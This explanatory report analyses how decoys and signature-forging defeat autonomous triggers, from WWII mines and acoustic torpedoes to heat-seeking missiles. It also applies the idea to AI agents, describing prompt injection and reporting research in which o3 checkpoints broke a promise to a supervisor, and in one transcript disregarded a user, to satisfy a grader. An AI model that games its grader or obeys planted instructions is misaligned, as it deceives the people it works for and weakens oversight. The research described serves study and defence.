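# How adversaries exploit autonomous systems that act on proxy signals

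## How a machine acts on a signature instead of its target

Many machines act without a person judging each case. A sea mine explodes under a passing ship, a missile steers itself into an aircraft, an email filter deletes a fraudulent message, and an AI agent (a language model that takes actions through tools such as a browser, email or a command line) carries out a user's request. Each machine measures something that usually accompanies the ship, the aircraft, the fraud or the user's wishes, such as noise, heat or wording, rather than detecting the thing itself. It acts when the measurement fits a pattern, called a proxy signal, and works well as long as the pattern and the thing it stands for occur together.

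An opponent who learns the signature a machine responds to can produce it where the target is absent, so that the machine wastes its action or turns it against its owner. The opponent can also hide the signature where the target is present, so that the machine does not act. Navies did both to each other's mines and torpedoes in the Second World War, and attackers now try the same on AI agents. The technologies are very different, but a small set of terms describes the weakness in both.

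### Target profiles

The most useful general account is *Target Profiles*, a 2019 arms control discussion paper that Richard Moyes wrote for Article 36, a British non-profit that works for public scrutiny of weapons. By then, diplomats had discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for about five years without settling what the term covered. Moyes proposed starting with the process that all the weapons under discussion share. A sensor produces data about the surroundings, a machine analyses the data without any person evaluating it, and the weapon applies force at a particular time and place if the analysis meets certain conditions.

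Moyes contrasts sensor-driven weapons with ordinary guns and bombs, which apply force to a "where and when". Someone judges that the enemy is at a certain spot and fires at that spot. The shell needs no description of the target, which can be anything with a location. A sensor-driven weapon applies force to a "what", so it needs a description of the target in terms its sensor can register. This description is the target profile, the set of conditions under which the system will apply force.

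A common type of anti-personnel mine contains a spring that compresses under a load, and the mine explodes when the load exceeds 10 kg. Its whole target profile is "weight greater than 10 kg", so a child, a goat or a truck can set it off as readily as an enemy soldier can. An anti-vehicle mine may need more than 150 kg. That profile is narrower, because fewer things that might cross the mine are that heavy, but it still doesn't specify a vehicle.

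Moyes draws two overlapping circles, one for the intended targets and one for the things that match the weapon's target profile. Where the circles overlap, the weapon does what its designers wanted. The rest of the profile circle contains things that will trigger the weapon unintentionally, and the rest of the target circle contains real targets that won't trigger it. A weapon programmed with the acoustic signature of one particular enemy ship has few unintended matches, while the 10 kg mine has many. Neither mechanism distinguishes intended matches from unintended ones, because both kinds produce the same reading.

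In a later podcast, *Target profiles and labels*, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) described the profile as a "bundle of assumptions about the outside world". Designers first translate a human idea, such as "tank", into a pattern of sensor data, and the machine then compares new data with that pattern. Errors can occur at either step. The assumptions may also hold in one place and fail in another. A heat profile for vehicle engines detects tanks in an empty desert but matches cars near a town.

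Weapons that act on signatures are already common. The International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives as examples mines, some loitering munitions (which circle over an area until they detect a matching signature), the automatic guns that defend ships against missiles, and the active protection systems on armoured vehicles. These weapons' sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape, velocity, weight, or acoustic and electromagnetic signals. The technology may be rudimentary and need not involve AI.

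The law of armed conflict requires people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, which takes more than any profile provides. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides this duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target legally, and confirming that the object about to be attacked is the one the information describes. A pressure mine only gathers information. Nobody checks whether its reading is reliable, and this is the check an opponent would most want left out.

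### Terms for the contest

This report defines four terms broadly enough to cover email filters and AI agents as well as weapons. The *target class* is the set of things a system is meant to act on, such as enemy vehicles for an anti-vehicle mine. The *signature* is the measurable pattern that the system takes as a sign of the target class, such as a load above 150 kg for the mine. The *trigger* is the rule that makes the system act on a matching signature without a person judging the case. A *false trigger* is an action set off by something outside the target class, by accident or by design. A farmer who drives a tractor over the mine causes one by accident.

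*Forging* means producing the signature without being a member of the target class. Armies do this when they push a heavy roller across a minefield ahead of their tanks so that its weight sets off the mines. *Suppression* is the reverse, being a member of the target class without showing the signature, as when a ship stops its engines near a mine triggered by engine noise. A *decoy* is an object or text made to carry a forged signature and draw the system's action. Examples include the flare an aircraft drops to imitate the heat of its engines and the planted text in a prompt injection, an attack that places words in material an AI agent reads so that the agent treats them as an instruction. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, trace how such input can alter the agent's reasoning, then its use of a tool, and through the tool the state of an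 outside system. This sequence corresponds to a weapon's chain from sensor to force.

An adversary can sometimes suppress an attack by forging a signature. Diplomats have suggested that weapons might carry a second profile for things they must spare, so that a weapon would hold its fire if it detected, say, the emblem on an ambulance. Moyes objects that such a rule could put the status of the red cross and red crescent at risk once it became known that the markings stop certain weapons. A combatant could, for example, paint the emblem on a truck to avoid being attacked. This case is hypothetical, but any rule that spares bystanders by their appearance gives opponents another signature to copy.

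### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and threshold

Most sensors return a quantity, and someone has to choose how high it must be before the machine acts. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who cares about a goal G, which has some value in every state of the world, but who cannot observe G and so relies on a proxy M. The regulator picks a threshold c and accepts every state in which M ≥ c. Similarly, a trigger assigns each object a score M and acts when M ≥ c, regardless of the true value of G.

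The trigger's hit rate is the share of true targets that set it off, and its false-alarm rate is the share of other things that do. Both rates fall as the threshold c rises. Requiring a stronger signature excludes some bystanders, but it also excludes true targets with weak signatures, such as a tank with a cold engine or one half hidden behind a wall. In Moyes's terms, a very narrow profile risks missing an intended target whose data do not match it closely enough, while a cruder one risks hitting things nobody meant to attack.

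Suppose, for example, that bystanders' scores follow a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and true targets' scores follow the same curve centered on 3.7. A threshold of about 2.05 then gives a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. Raising the threshold to 3 cuts false alarms to roughly one in 740 bystanders, but the hit rate drops to 76%. Changing the threshold cannot improve both rates at once. To do that, designers need a measurement that separates the two groups better, through a cleaner sensor or an additional feature.

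### What decoys do to the numbers

An operator probably cares most about the share of the machine's actions that land on true targets, which depends on both rates and on how many things of each kind the machine meets. With 10 targets, 100 bystanders and the threshold at 2.05, the trigger fires on average on 9.5 targets and 2 bystanders, so 9.5 of 11.5 actions, or 83%, are correct. If an opponent adds 40 decoys that set off the trigger 90% of the time, they draw 36 more actions on average, and the correct share falls to 20%. If the real targets also suppress their signature, so that the hit rate drops from 95% to 30%, the share falls to about 7%.

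| Situation | Actions on targets | Actions on bystanders | Actions on decoys | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 targets, 100 bystanders | 9.5 | 2 | 0 | 83% |
| 40 decoys added | 9.5 | 2 | 36 | 20% |
| Decoys and suppression | 3 | 2 | 36 | 7% |

Suppose a machine encounters T targets, B bystanders and D decoys. If its hit rate is h, its false-alarm rate is f and the deco
success rate is d, the share of its actions that are correct is hT / (hT + fB + dD).

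The machine is the same in the first row and the second. It still fires on 95% of true targets and 2% of ordinary bystanders. But if decoys count as non-targets, its false-alarm rate is now 27%, since 38 of the 140 non-targets set off the trigger. An error rate from a trial without an opponent is a poor guide to performance against one, because the rate depends on the mix of objects in the trial as well as on the machine, and an opponent can change that mix.

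When a system has limited ammunition, wasted actions matter as much as the percentages. If the machine in the example has ten shots and encounters objects that match the signature in random order, it hits about eight targets with no interference, about two when there are decoys, and on average fewer than one when the targets also hide.

A stricter threshold reduces accidental errors but does little against decoys. Raising the threshold from 2.05 to 3 lifts the correct share from 83% to 98% without decoys, but only from 20% to 23% with the 40 decoys present, and the machine then misses a quarter of the undisguised targets. Decoys that fool the trigger 90% of the time have scores close to those of real targets (in the bell-curve model they average about 3.3, against 3.7), so almost any threshold that excludes them also excludes the targets. Loosening the threshold is not a practical answer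 to suppression either. Restoring the hit rate from 30% to 95% would require a threshold so low that the trigger fired on more than half of all bystanders.

Clearing bystanders away also does little against decoys. According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons now operate only where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers, and almost all have a human supervisor who can intervene in real time. Keeping people out is a sensible protection against accidents, but removing all 100 bystanders from the example while leaving the decoys in place raises the correct share only from 20% to 21%. The supervisor may help more, if they have time to look and a source of information besides the forged signal.

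A *discriminant*, a feature that distinguishes true targets from decoys, would help. To bring the correct share back to three in four without losing any hits, the machine in the example would have to reject 97% of the 40 decoys, or 99.7% of 400. The price of a decoy therefore matters, because an opponent who can make copies cheaply can use many of them even if most fail.

### Accidents, inside gaming and outside gaming

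People often say that a system "was fooled" or "gamed its rules" when describing failures with quite different causes. The simplest of these failures is sensor error, in which something outside the target class matches the signature by accident. Minor and colleagues point out that missile-defence systems have made this error, firing on civilian aircraft because the aircraft fell within their target profiles.

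Even without an adversary, errors can be harder to notice in systems that learn from examples, because the designers may not know which signature the machine uses. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of features of the disease. Moyes anticipated the same problem in weapons, where a learned profile may wrongly match things that a person would not think resemble the target, so a commander can hardly predict them.

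Specification gaming is a different failure, in which a system meets the letter of a stated goal or rule while defeating its purpose. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) repeats some well-known examples from a list kept by the researcher Victoria Krakovna, including a program that returned an empty list because an empty list counts as sorted. No outsider was involved. The developers had set up a search for a high score, and it produced a program that scored well without doing the task.

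Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured a recent form of this in language models. Developers train these models partly by having an automated grader score their outputs, and a model can learn to aim for what the grader rewards instead of what the developers want. The researchers trained some copies of a model on invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task, and other copies on invented documents implying that it rewards honesty. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to choose between finishing the work and keeping a promise to a supervisor. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model, from a training run without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time after the documents about finishing the task and 9% of the time after those about honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, which suggests that the model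 became more sensitive to the grader as training went on.

In adversarial specification gaming, an outsider, rather than the system itself, satisfies the literal condition that triggers the system, so that it acts against its purpose. A mine set off by a mine-clearing roller is working exactly as its rule prescribes. Better sensors may not help, because the sensor already measures the weight correctly. Stopping a system from gaming its own goals does not help either. An AI agent with no tendency to please a grader can still follow a forged instruction, because its developers built it to follow instructions and the forgery looks like one.

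In practice, the two kinds of gaming can probably reinforce each other. In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues picked as an illustration and not as a typical case, a user asked for an odd number while a metadata block showed a grader that rewarded even ones, and the late checkpoint disregarded the user. Anyone able to plant such a block in a model's input could forge a signature that training had created by accident.

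The closest established term for the outsider's version is "adversarial Goodhart". Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant sort such collapses into four kinds. In the adversarial kind, an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's causes the collapse. They call one subtype "cobra effects", in which the agent exploits a reward offered by the regulator, as in the possibly legendary story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Another is "adversarial misalignment", in which the regulator offers the agent nothing, but the agent acts knowing that the regulator will select by a certain metric.

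Decoys are a form of adversarial misalignment. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model of it, the regulator's metric equals the goal plus another quantity, M = G + X. The agent knows this and favours states that have high X and serve its own interests, so the regulator's selection on M works partly in the agent's favour. A decoy is an extreme case in which G is absent and X alone is high enough to pass the threshold. Suppression fits the same equation with the sign reversed, since G is high and the opponent lowers X until M falls below the threshold.

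However, writers on machine learning also use "adversarial Goodhart" for gaming from inside the system. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies it to a policy, meaning the model under training, that manipulates the proxy its trainers use to score it. Manheim's "input spoofing and filtering", in which an opponent manufactures false evidence or hides true evidence, is closer to the outsider's methods of forging and suppression. But that definition concerns the data from which a victim learns, and a mine or missile in service is no longer learning and may never have learned. This reference therefore uses its own label, "adversarial specification gaming", which is not a standard term. It covers only cases in which someone outside the system supplies or withholds the signature and the trigger then works as written.

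## Mines and acoustic torpedoes, 1939 to 1945

Most sea mines in 1939 were contact mines, which float below the surface on a cable and explode when a ship strikes them. In the first week of the Second World War, sinkings off eastern England raised the suspicion that Germany was using another kind. Germany had laid mines on the seabed that fired when a steel hull passed overhead and changed the magnetic field around them. These were influence mines, which a ship can set off without touching them. Others respond to the sound of engines and propellers, or to the slight drop in water pressure beneath a moving ship. Naval Gazing (2017), a blog on naval history, dates the first pressure mines to the same war and notes that they work only in a limited range of depths, because waves can set them off in shallow water.

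Britain was better prepared for magnetic mines than Germany expected. According to the chapter *The Sea Approaches and Coastal Waters* in Stephen Roskill's official history of the naval war, the British had laid magnetic mines off Zeebrugge in 1918, and in July 1939 they tested a sweep, a device for setting off such mines harmlessly. The sweep worked reasonably well on British mines, but before the British could design one for German mines, they had to discover the "firing rule", the exact magnetic change that set the mine off.

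The British learned how the German magnetic mine worked on 23 November 1939, when Lieutenant-Commander J. G. D. Ouvry took apart one that a German aircraft had dropped on the mudflats at Shoeburyness, in the Thames estuary. British mines fired on the rate of change in the horizontal part of the magnetic field, which their designers had picked because it is stronger, according to a contemporary account quoted in The Engineer's *November 1945*. The German mine fired on the amount of change in the vertical part, and only if the ship's north magnetic pole pointed downwards, as it does in ships built in the northern hemisphere. A sweep modelled on the British mine could easily have produced the wrong signature.

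Mines of all types sank 79 merchant ships in the first four months of the war, and at one point in November 1939 only one of the three deep channels into the Thames was open. Yet Germany had laid only about 470 magnetic mines in the first three months, from a stock of some 1,500.

### Degaussing and sweeping

One British countermeasure was to suppress a ship's magnetic field by degaussing, in which a crew runs direct current through a cable around the hull to create a magnetic field that opposes the hull's own. The cancellation is never perfect, so a degaussed ship can still set off a sensitive mine or one close beneath it. Roskill writes that degaussing did not make ships immune or reduce the need for sweeping, though it gave merchant crews more confidence in mined waters. It was also expensive, because every ship needed the equipment and someone had to maintain it. Roskill compares the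 effort to that of arming the whole merchant fleet.

Minesweepers cleared magnetic mines by imitating a ship's magnetic field. In the British LL sweep, a small vessel towed two floating electric cables of different lengths and passed a current between their ends through the seawater. This produced a field like a large ship's, some way behind the vessel. A mine can explode only once, so a false trigger removes it for good. The sweeper crossed each mine before its cables did, so it had to be degaussed to suppress its own magnetic signature. The distance between the vessel and the false field helped protect it from the explosions. The *Borde*, an earlier improvised minesweeper with a large magnet in its bows, set off mines ahead of itself and proved very vulnerable to the blasts.

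A Navy League history describes how American minesweepers lowered noise-making "hammer boxes" from their bows to imitate the sound of a ship and set off acoustic mines at what the crew hoped was a safe distance. The pressure change a ship causes is much harder to imitate, because that takes something about the size of a ship moving through the water.

Mine designers replied with counter-countermeasures, changes to a system meant to defeat a known form of forging or suppression. A later US Navy training slide, the Federation of American Scientists' *Mine Counter-Counter Measures (MCCM)*, lists three that bear on the trigger:

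- A ship counter lets a set number of signatures pass before the mine fires. If the number is eight, a sweeper can cross seven times without result and the next vessel, perhaps a tanker, sets off the explosion. A crew that does not know the setting cannot tell a clear channel from one whose mines are still counting.
- Delayed or intermittent arming keeps the mine switched off for a time, so that a sweep during that time finds nothing.
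- Combined sensors make the mine fire only when two signatures, such as magnetism and sound, occur together.

Ship counters, arming delays and combined sensors all have drawbacks for the minelayer. A counter that skips the first seven activations spares ships as well as sweeps, and a mine with an arming delay can't sink a ship until it arms. Combined sensors make forging harder, because the sweeper has to produce both signatures at once, but they make suppression easier, because a ship is safe if it hides either one. If degaussing keeps the magnetic sensor below its threshold on eight passes in ten, it protects the ship on at least eight passes in ten from a mine that also requires sound, however noisy the engines are.

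Even so, mine designers evidently thought the trade-off worthwhile. According to a US Navy textbook reproduced on Gene Slover's US Navy Pages, a number of mines contain two of the three influence sensors. Some later Soviet and Russian mines fire only on the sound of one model of gas turbine used in American warships. A sweeper would have to know which sound triggers the mine and be able to copy it, and Naval Gazing concludes that sweeping these mines is no longer practical.

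### How the T-5 steered

In September 1943 Germany introduced the T-5, an acoustic torpedo that steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. The Germans named it *Zaunkönig* (wren), and the British called it Gnat. The most detailed account of the Allied response is *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, a chapter of the US Navy's analysis of the antisubmarine war.

Germany intended the T-5, a torpedo that steered by sound, for use against the warships that escorted convoys. An escort charging at a submarine is a poor target for an ordinary torpedo because it moves fast and presents a narrow bow. But its speed also makes it loud, so the T-5 could hit it from ahead. The Allies had not thought of this use until prisoners told them about it in the summer of 1943.

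A T-5 began its run on a straight course set by a gyroscope and aimed to intercept the target ship. For the first 500 metres, its hydrophones (underwater microphones) could not control the rudder. This helped to prevent the torpedo from homing on the submarine that had fired it, which might otherwise have been the nearest loud object. The firing tables set a minimum range so that the target's propellers would still be at least 200 metres ahead when homing began.

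Two hydrophones in the nose then steered the torpedo. In the torpedoes the Americans later captured, one hydrophone pointed 30 degrees left of the bow and the other 30 degrees right, and each fed its own electrical channel. When the signal in one channel exceeded the other by a certain margin, 2 or 3 decibels (dB) for ordinary ship noise, the rudder went hard over to the stronger side. Decibels express ratios; 6 dB is double the sound pressure and 20 dB is ten times. The rudder responded to the ratio between the channels rather than to loudness because a ship sounds much louder at 50 yards than at 1,000.

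The torpedo had to recover from a miss. Most torpedoes fired from ahead could not turn sharply enough to stay on course for the propellers, so they passed behind the ship at first. The ship was then behind the torpedo, where its hydrophones were least sensitive. If the rudder had returned to the centre whenever the signal faded, the torpedo would have kept moving away from the ship. On shots from ahead, the rudder instead stayed hard over until the opposite channel became stronger by the required margin, so the torpedo circled until it detected the ship again. For shots from behind, the crew could choose another setting, which returned the torpedo to its original course if it received no steering signal for several seconds.

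Ships gained limited protection from suppressing their noise. Slowing from 15 knots to 7 cut the torpedo's homing range to about a fifth, but it exposed the ship to ordinary torpedoes. Masking the propellers with bubbles halved the range at best. A ship could also outrun the torpedo at 20 knots or more, but many ships were too slow.

### The towed noisemaker

The main Allied countermeasure was a decoy adapted from minesweeping. To sweep acoustic mines, navies already towed pairs of parallel steel bars. Water flowing between the bars made them strike together, producing far more high-frequency noise than a ship does. The British anti-torpedo version, Foxer, had two noisemakers, and the American version, FXR, had one. Work had begun before the first attack because of intelligence reports. According to Navy Office, Melbourne's *South-West Pacific Anti-Submarine Report* (1944), a complete escort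 group had twin Foxers 17 days after the first reported casualty.

An acoustic torpedo steers toward whichever source is loudest at its hydrophones, so both the loudness and the position of a noisemaker matter. Sound pressure falls by half, or 6 dB, each time the distance doubles. If a ship tows a noisemaker 200 yards behind its propellers, and the noisemaker is 12 dB louder than the ship (four times the sound pressure at the same distance), the two sound equally loud at any point four times as far from the noisemaker as from the propellers. On the line between them, this point is 40 yards from the propellers and 160 yards from the noisemaker.

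If the noisemaker is E decibels louder than the propellers and is towed L yards behind them, the two are equally loud at a point L / (1 + 10^(E/20)) yards directly behind the propellers. The points of equal loudness in all directions form a circle, and the noisemaker is louder everywhere outside it. For 12 dB and 200 yards, the circle is 107 yards across and reaches 40 yards behind the propellers, about 52 to either side and 67 ahead. At 20 dB, it reaches only 18 yards behind them. Doubling the tow to 400 yards doubles all these distances, so a longer tow needs a louder noisemaker to keep the same protection near the ship.

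Even a loud decoy could not protect a ship that lay between it and the torpedo. A torpedo fired from almost straight ahead could steer accurately toward the decoy and hit the ship on the way. The American analysts called this a direct hit and at first calculated that the submarine would have to be within about 3 degrees of the ship's bow. A ship could avoid this by never heading directly at the submarine, but that was awkward for an escort trying to attack it.

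A shot from a little further off the bow, about 10 to 20 degrees, was also risky because the torpedo might pass so close to the ship's propellers that their noise turned it away from the decoy. It could then pursue the ship with the decoy behind it. The analysts calculated that a noisemaker 200 yards astern had to be about 10 dB louder than the ship to prevent this.

### One noisemaker or two

A ship was still in danger after its decoy noisemaker appeared to have worked. A torpedo that missed the noisemaker circled back and approached it from behind. It could then pass over the noisemaker and be pointing at the ship. Whether it turned back toward the noisemaker or continued toward the ship depended on how sensitive its hydrophones were to sound from behind, which the Allies did not know in 1943.

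A torpedo 20 yards past the noisemaker and 180 yards short of the propellers is nine times as far from the ship as from the noisemaker. This difference adds 19 dB to whatever advantage the noisemaker has at the source. The table shows how many decibels stronger the noisemaker's signal would be than the ship's in the torpedo's receiver if the ship lay in the direction in which the receiver is most sensitive.

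| Sensitivity astern | Noisemaker 12 dB louder than ship | Noisemaker 30 dB louder than ship |
|---|---|---|
| Same as ahead | +31 | +49 |
| 30 dB lower | +1 | +19 |
| 42 dB lower | −11 | +7 |
| None | Ship only | Ship only |

These figures apply to a single instant. The analysts traced whole paths on paper with transparent templates, because a torpedo already in a tight turn could fall back behind the decoy before the ship's noise began to steer it. They judged a 12 dB noisemaker adequate if the torpedo's sensitivity astern was 30 dB lower. No noisemaker was reliable if the torpedo received nothing from behind.

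British intelligence suggested in May 1943 that the torpedo might detect sound mainly from ahead, so the British towed two noisemakers about 100 yards apart. When the torpedo passed one, the other would be off to its side, where its hydrophones could still detect it. The first American studies assumed that the torpedo was equally sensitive in all directions, which would make one noisemaker enough. Prisoners' reports that the hydrophones were along the torpedo's sides supported this assumption, but their reports later proved false.

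The Americans' own path-tracing soon confirmed that two noisemakers were safer. They still issued one, because a second required cumbersome steering gear to keep the two apart, and most of their evidence suggested that one was enough. In January 1944, engineers finished measuring a copy of the nose of the T-4, the T-5's predecessor, which they had built from a prisoner's description. The copy's sensitivity fell by no more than 28 dB in any direction, which strengthened the evidence that one was enough.

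In June 1944 an American task group captured the submarine U-505 with two T-5s aboard. Measurements that August showed that the T-5 was 42 dB less sensitive to sound from astern than in its most sensitive direction. This difference was 14 dB larger than the reconstructed T-4 had indicated, which was worse for the Allies. Based on the figures in the table, a 12 dB noisemaker would have lost control of such a torpedo.

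By then the Americans had a louder model, the FXR Mk 4. The capture showed that the T-5 was most sensitive at about 27.5 kHz, a higher frequency than they had expected. This favored the decoy, because a noisemaker's output falls off less than a ship's at higher frequencies. At 27.5 kHz the Mk 4 was about 30 dB louder than a destroyer escort (a small antisubmarine warship), but if the torpedo ran 50 yards past the decoy instead of 20, the ship's signal would be stronger by 2 or 3 dB. The analysts concluded that there was still some chance of a hit from behind, and they would have recommended a longer tow if they had not expected to test the torpedoes soon.

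### Twenty runs in October 1944

In October 1944 the Americans observed 20 runs of the captured type of torpedo in detail. In most runs the torpedo was set to return to its original course, which was parallel to the ship's, because this made a hit from behind most likely. The single noisemaker still gave good protection. The older FXR Mk 2 did as well as the louder Mk 4, except on one run when its output was erratic.

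The reason was that the torpedoes approached the noisemaker in huge zigzags, a flaw nobody had predicted. They often turned side-on to it before the rudder reversed. If the ship was making 15 knots or more, a torpedo lost so much ground that it could not overtake the noisemaker. Behind slower ships, a torpedo sometimes circled in ahead of the noisemaker, but at an angle from which the noisemaker still controlled its steering. No torpedo passed directly over the noisemaker, so the situation that had worried the analysts for a year never arose.

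A post-war study of the electronics explained why the torpedo weaved. Clattering pipes produce sharper peaks of sound than propellers do, about 20 dB above the average level compared with about 14 dB. When the noisemaker was close and loud, these peaks raised the difference between the two channels needed to reverse the rudder from 2 or 3 dB to more than 12 dB. The channels never differed by more than 12 dB for sound from any direction, so the rudder did not reverse until the torpedo had turned far enough for the noisemaker's signal to weaken.

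The Allies had designed their decoy to be loud, and by chance it also upset the torpedo's steering. One drawback was that the torpedo's wide zigzags increased the risk of a direct hit. In tests, one torpedo fired from 11 degrees off the bow hit the ship, while three fired from about 20 degrees missed by at least 100 feet. Escorts were already under instruction to keep any submarine more than 20 degrees off the bow. This was meant to prevent hits by torpedoes that the ship's noise had pulled off course. The real T-5 turned out not to pose that danger, but the tests showed that the instruction also gave enough protection against direct hits.

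The tests were good evidence about the torpedoes tested but weaker evidence about others, because electronic parts recovered in France showed that some T-5s had a different amplifier, which might not produce the weave. In December 1944 the British approved a single noisemaker, partly because of the American runs. They towed it at 400 yards because they could not explain the weave or be sure it would always occur.

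### What the record of hits leaves out

By the end of the war in Europe, the Allies had identified 51 probable T-5 hits, 32 on antisubmarine ships and 19 on merchant vessels. Of the 32 antisubmarine ships, seven were towing noisemakers, three were moving at under 9 knots, and 22 were probably using no countermeasure.

Without the number of torpedoes fired at each group, comparing 22 with 7 cannot show whether noisemakers made a ship three times as safe. Two invented cases, each with 300 torpedoes, show how much the answer could vary.

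| Invented case | Hit rate with noisemaker | Hit rate without |
|---|---|---|
| 200 fired at ships with noisemakers, 100 at ships without | 7 of 200, or 3.5% | 22 of 100, or 22% |
| 30 fired at ships with noisemakers, 270 at ships without | 7 of 30, or 23% | 22 of 270, or 8% |

The noisemaker is an excellent defence in the first case and apparently a harmful one in the second, yet both cases would have left the same record of hits. The Allies had no record of most of the misses. A swept mine explodes, so the crew know at once that the sweep has worked. A torpedo that chased a noisemaker until its battery ran down usually left no sign that anyone had fired it. The US Navy tried to develop nets, explosive streamers and other devices to detonate a decoyed torpedo before it reached the ship, partly to provide such evidence and to help the crews' morale. It never issued them, because they were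 fragile, hard to handle and unreliable.

NavWeaps' *Torpedoes*, a later reference page that draws on the naval historian John Campbell, puts the number of T-5s expended in the war at about 640. Fifty-one hits would then be a success rate of about 8%, which agrees with the analysts' view that only a small percentage hit. This rate does not show how many misses the noisemakers caused, because some torpedoes were probably duds and others must have been badly aimed or too slow. The analysts hoped that German records of individual torpedoes would settle the matter, but even those covered only submarines that got home to report.

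The Navy Office, Melbourne, report of September 1944 listed 28 estimated T-5 casualties. With two possible exceptions, none of the ships had followed the recommended tactics or had British twin Foxers "streamed and working". That is encouraging, but it doesn't count ships whose gear had failed as failures of the Foxer, and a captain needs to know how often the gear fails. Two of the seven towing ships in the American count had single British noisemakers in poor condition. At least two of the seven most likely suffered direct hits, which a working noisemaker could not have prevented.

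German commanders, by contrast, counted successes that had not happened. In the T-5's first battle, around convoys ONS 18 and ON 202 in September 1943, submarines sank three escorts and damaged a fourth, but a German order claimed 12 sunk and three damaged. Several Allied ships had reported torpedoes exploding in their wakes, and a submerged crew probably could not tell these explosions from hits. Another chapter of the American analysis, *Aircraft Defeat U-boats Attempted Come-back and Force Adoption of Maximum Submergence*, suggests that this overestimate helps explain why Germany sent many more submarines against the North Atlantic convoys in October.

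The T-5 had little success that month, as noisemakers were entering service. But the Allies were also routing convoys around the submarines, and in October they sank 22 submarines in the northern Atlantic, 17 of them from the air. Fewer submarines came close enough to fire, so the fall in hits is not evidence that the noisemakers worked. The October 1944 runs are much better evidence, because observers knew when each torpedo started and could see where it went.

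### The price of the decoy and the German replies

A ship towing a noisemaker could not manoeuvre freely and had to keep to speeds the gear could withstand, which were 12 to 19 knots for FXR Mk 2. The noise interfered with the sonar the ship used to find submarines and warned them early that an escort was coming. According to the Melbourne report, these drawbacks, together with bad weather and faults in the early gear, made Foxer unpopular, and for a considerable time a number of escorts carried it without using it.

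A crew also could not wait for a submarine to appear before putting the noisemaker in the water. In 7 of the 14 incidents involving escorts up to May 1944, nobody suspected the submarine was there until it was within 2,500 yards. Disposable noisemakers would have avoided the drag of a towline, but the ship would have had to launch one at least every 90 seconds for as long as an attack was possible. They would have been practical for general use only with a detector that warned of an approaching torpedo, which the US Navy did not have.

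The torpedo kept sinking escorts but did not change the course of the campaign. *Failure at Sea* (Syrett, 1995) describes acoustic torpedoes hitting HMS *Woodpecker*, *Gould* and *Asphodel* during the German operations of February and March 1944. Germany lost ten submarines in those operations and sank four warships and one tanker.

One German response was reportedly to order crews not to fire the T-5 near a noisemaker unless the submarine was almost in the target's wake. The order made technical sense because a torpedo fired from within about 30 degrees of the stern, on the setting for shots from behind, could lose its steering signal after passing the decoy and return to its original course. It could then come close enough to home in on the ship's propellers. If crews obeyed, noisemakers protected ships by preventing shots from other directions. Even a complete list of torpedoes fired would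 not show those successes.

Germany also tried to make the torpedo itself harder to decoy. NavWeaps describes the T-11, or *Zaunkönig 2*, as an improved T-5 that was less susceptible to Foxer, but gives no combat results. The blog Weapons and Warfare describes a later homing device that turned the torpedo in a semicircle when it detected noise directly ahead, so that it would bypass the noisemaker and find the ship beyond. The American analysts mention no such circuit in the torpedoes they examined, and the blog's claim needs better support.

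The analysts were more concerned about T-5s with the other amplifier, which they had never tested against a noisemaker. Without the weave, they would have wanted to tow FXR Mk 4 at 400 yards instead of 200. They wrote that further trials would have been well worth making if the war had continued, but that the German surrender had made them unnecessary.

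## Heat-seeking missiles and flares, from the 1950s

The contest over the acoustic torpedo ended with the war, but designers of heat-seeking missiles and designers of decoys have been countering each other's work since the 1950s. *Aircraft Infrared Principles, Signatures, Threats, and Countermeasures* (White, 2012) describes this work for students on the US Navy's electronic warfare courses, but leaves out the secret details of particular missiles.

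All warm objects emit infrared radiation, which has longer wavelengths than visible light. The hot metal in a jet engine, typically at 450 to 650°C, emits most strongly at 3 to 4 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre). A heat-seeking missile steers by this radiation. Unlike a radar, it sends out no signal for the target to detect, so the pilot's first warning may be the flash of the launch, with a few seconds left to respond.

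The US Navy developed the first heat-seeking anti-aircraft missile, the Sidewinder, in the late 1940s. Taiwanese pilots first fired it in combat on 24 September 1958, against Chinese MiG-17s that were faster and more manoeuvrable than their F-86s. The Soviet Union soon built an almost exact copy. Most early missiles had detectors that worked best at the shorter infrared wavelengths, where hot engine parts are bright but exhaust gases and the airframe are not. Those engine parts are visible mainly from behind, so the missiles were of little use from the side or the front.

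### How a spinning disk finds the target

The missile's telescope focuses the scene onto a small spinning disk called a reticle. Behind it, a single detector measures how much infrared gets through. One half of the disk has alternating clear and opaque spokes, and the other half is a uniform film that passes 50% of the radiation. The detector forms no image, so the missile can work out the target's direction only from the timing of the signal.

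Suppose the aircraft's image, a small dot, falls to one side of the disk's centre. The dot's signal flickers while the spokes sweep across it and is steady while the film covers it. In White's example, the disk turns 100 times a second and the spokes produce a flicker of 1,000 cycles a second, so the detector receives 100 bursts of flicker every second. If the dot were a quarter of a turn further round the disk, each burst would start a quarter of a turn later. The missile's electronics compare the start of the bursts with the disk's rotation to find the dot's direction. Motors then turn the telescope in that direction until the dot is at the centre, where the flicker disappears.

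The missile steers toward a point ahead of the aircraft, rather than where the telescope points. Two objects are on a collision course if the bearing from one to the other stays constant as they get closer, so the missile turns whenever the aircraft's bearing changes.

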